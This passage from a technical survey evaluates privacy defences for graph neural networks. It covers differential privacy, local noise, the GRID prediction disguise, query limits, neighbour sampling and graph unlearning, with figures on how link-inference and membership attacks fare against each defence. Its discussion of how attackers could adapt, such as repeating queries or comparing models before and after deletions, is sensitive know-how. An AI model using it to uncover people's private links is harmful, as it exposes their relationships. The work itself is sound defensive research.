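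*GRID* includes GAP among the defences it compares. In tests of graph attention networks with ε set to 1, GAP reduced accuracy to as low as 60%, compared with 85.6% on Cora and 70.5% on the chemical dataset AIDS without a defence. Cora is an unfavourable case for GAP because its papers have only about four links each. The results show that strong privacy can substantially reduce accuracy on a sparse graph, but the comparison doesn't include a network that ignores links, so it doesn't show whether using them still improved accuracy.

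### Noise that users add themselves

In local privacy, the noise goes in before the operator sees the data. To report one of C possible labels, a person can use a generalised form of the coin toss in EdgeRand, sending the true label with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + C − 1)

and a random other label the rest of the time. For a yes-or-no label and an ε of 1, the report is true 73% of the time. With the 40 subject areas of Tape-Arxiv23, it is true only 6.5% of the time, and it takes an ε of 5 to raise that to 79%.

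Long lists of features are harder still, because the privacy budget has to cover them all. Message passing can recover some of the lost accuracy. If the noise is independent from person to person, averaging over 100 neighbours shrinks it to about a tenth of its size. Averaging over a wider neighbourhood reduces the noise further but also blurs real differences between people.

*Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* tested local methods in 2026 on a GCN trained on Tape-Arxiv23 with features from the language model Linq-Embed-Mistral:

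- Six ways of adding noise to the features, with an ε of 5, weakened the link, label and membership attacks to varying degrees. They also made the model significantly less accurate. When the researchers varied ε between 0.1 and 10 for one of the methods, smaller values lowered both the link attack's success and the model's accuracy.
- Flipping links at random weakened the link attack, but with a noticeable loss of accuracy. The audit calls this a poor trade-off.
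- Randomising labels partly weakened the attack that takes a majority vote of neighbours' labels. It also made the model less accurate.

The attacks stayed the same throughout, so these results don't show how well an attacker would do after adapting to the noise. An attacker who knows the true labels of someone's friends could ignore the randomised ones and take the same vote as before.

Adding noise to the features also doesn't guarantee that links stay private. The real links still pass information between people, and the link attack probably did worse because the predictions had become less informative in general. Someone who can change an input could still look for links by checking whose predictions change.

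Without noise, the GCN's accuracy was 55.4% with simple text features and 71.4% with the language model's features. If adding noise lowered the second figure below 55.4%, the operator would do better with the simple text features, which also generally leak less.

### Disguising similar predictions

On Cora, the average cosine similarity of two papers' predictions is 0.94 if the papers are linked and 0.63 if they aren't. *GRID* alters the finished model's answers so that linked nodes look no more alike than nodes a few links apart:

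1. Choose a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every link whose two predictions are suspiciously similar. On CiteSeer, this takes 1,569 of 3,323 papers.
2. For each chosen node, look for a small change to its prediction vector that makes it about as similar to its neighbours as to nodes three links away.
3. Keep the most likely label the same, keep the probabilities adding up to 1, and limit the total change to 0.4.

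For example, the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) could become (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The predicted label never changes, so the model's accuracy stays the same. But a service that uses the probabilities, for instance to decide which cases a person should review, would get 50% confidence instead of 70%. Computing the altered probabilities also took nearly two hours on PubMed, which has fewer than 20,000 papers.

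The table gives the AUC of two attacks on a GCN, with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs.

| Graph | Predictions alone, undefended | Predictions alone, disguised | With features and some links, undefended | With features and some links, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 0.942 | 0.691 | 0.981 | 0.711 |
| Cora | 0.930 | 0.685 | 0.964 | 0.704 |
| PubMed | 0.869 | 0.675 | 0.970 | 0.708 |

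The last column almost certainly understates what an attacker could do. In He and colleagues' tests on CiteSeer, an attack that compared only features scored 0.878. An attacker who has the features and knows about the disguise could ignore the predictions and probably do much better than 0.711. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples, but the score seems to be low because the disguise misled one particular attack.

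The paper tests an attacker who knows about the defence, including that it imitates nodes three links apart. This attacker trains on known links as before but also labels pairs three links apart as linked. On Cora, recall rose from 69% to 76%, while precision fell from 70% to 60%. The test is weak because the attacker deliberately trains on wrong labels. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks of this kind are possible and leave them to future work.

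The disguise is also less effective against attackers who change inputs. On a graph attention network trained on Cora, LinkTeller and the infiltration attack still found most of the links but produced many more false positives. LinkTeller's recall fell from 85% to 75% and its precision from 83% to 58%. The infiltration attack's recall fell from 94% to 83% and its precision from 92% to 64%.

Against attacks that only compare predictions, *GRID* needs less distortion than its competitors. To push the recall of an attack with a shadow dataset below 70% on CiteSeer, it changed each prediction by 0.147 on average. GAP needed 0.359, and MemGuard, which adds noise to predictions to hide membership, needed 0.825. MemGuard treats each prediction separately, so it doesn't target the similarity between neighbours. GAP distorts predictions more than *GRID* does, but it guarantees a limit on what any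 possible attack can learn, which *GRID* doesn't.

Fu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks*, study attackers who reconstruct the whole training graph's structure. They found that edge-level differential privacy either failed to prevent this or badly damaged accuracy. Their defence trains the model on a synthetic graph and repeatedly adjusts that graph to keep the model accurate while making the graph's structure less like the original. They report much less leakage with little loss of accuracy, but the method has no differential privacy guarantee.

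### Fewer details, random samples and query limits

Returning only labels, or rounding the probabilities, has almost no downside for the operator. Returning only labels prevents the LinkTeller attack, but attackers can partly adapt membership attacks to it, and other link attacks on inductive models work almost as well as before.

Rounding mostly forces an attacker to make larger changes. In the four-person graph, raising Ana's feature by 10% moves Ben's value from 0.278 to 0.306. If the service rounds to one decimal place, both appear as 0.3 and the attacker sees no change. Doubling Ana's feature moves Ben's value to 0.556, which appears as 0.6 and reveals the link, but the operator has a better chance of noticing the larger edit.

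Sampling neighbours at random adds random variation to the answers, but an attacker can repeat a query. Suppose a service samples 30 of a person's 290 friends for each answer. A particular friend has about a 10% chance of being in any one sample, but about a 90% chance of being in at least one of 22. A service can prevent this by reusing the same sample, though the friends in it then stay exposed. Song and colleagues' direction score also works fairly well despite sampling.

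To catch attacks like LinkTeller, Wu and colleagues suggest flagging customers who query the same people too often. An operator could use validation data to find a query limit that weakens the attack but leaves ordinary customers enough queries. Wu and colleagues propose setting the limit for each person in the graph instead of each customer, so that several attackers can't pool their queries, but honest customers interested in the same person would then share one limit too. They note that this kind of detection has no guarantee, and they concentrate on differential privacy instead.

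A query limit would help least against attacks that need few queries, such as the one by Zari and colleagues. An operator would also have to look for suspicious profiles and links.

### Deleting a person's data

When a user asks a company to delete a friendship or a whole account, removing it from the stored graph immediately stops message passing along the deleted links. However, the model's parameters may still hold traces of the deleted data from training. Retraining from scratch without that data removes the traces, but takes a lot of computation for a large model. Researchers have therefore developed unlearning methods, which adjust the existing parameters to approximate a retrained model.

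Deleting a link can draw attention to it and expose what someone wanted to hide. If a service deletes the friendship between Ana and Ben in the four-person graph, Ana's value rises from 0.417 to 1, while Ben's and Cal's fall to 0. An observer who saved the old values can tell that something changed near Ana, Ben and Cal, and may be able to work out which link disappeared.

*Unlearning Inversion Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes an attacker who knows part of the graph and can query the model after links are deleted, but doesn't need its answers from before the deletion. Unlearning tends to make the model much less confident about the nodes at either end of a deleted link. The attack therefore uses a different similarity cut-off for pairs that show this drop, and it found deleted links better than earlier attacks did. Retraining from scratch should avoid this particular trace,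 but it would not stop an attacker from comparing the model's answers before and after the deletion.

The differential privacy guarantee for EdgeRand or LapGraph covers a single noisy graph, so it doesn't automatically extend to later versions. If the operator keeps the old noise and removes a deleted link, anyone comparing the two versions can see the change. If the operator draws fresh noise every time the graph changes, the limits on privacy loss add up, which weakens the guarantee for all the friendships that remain.

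Suppose LastFM released a new EdgeRand graph each week with an ε of 5. Only about 12% of the links in any one graph would be real. But a real link has a 99.3% chance of appearing each week and a false one has a 0.67% chance, so about 95% of the links that appeared two weeks in a row would be real. An attacker who saw only a model's answers would learn more slowly, but over a year the limit on what could leak about a lasting friendship would still grow to 52 times the weekly ε.
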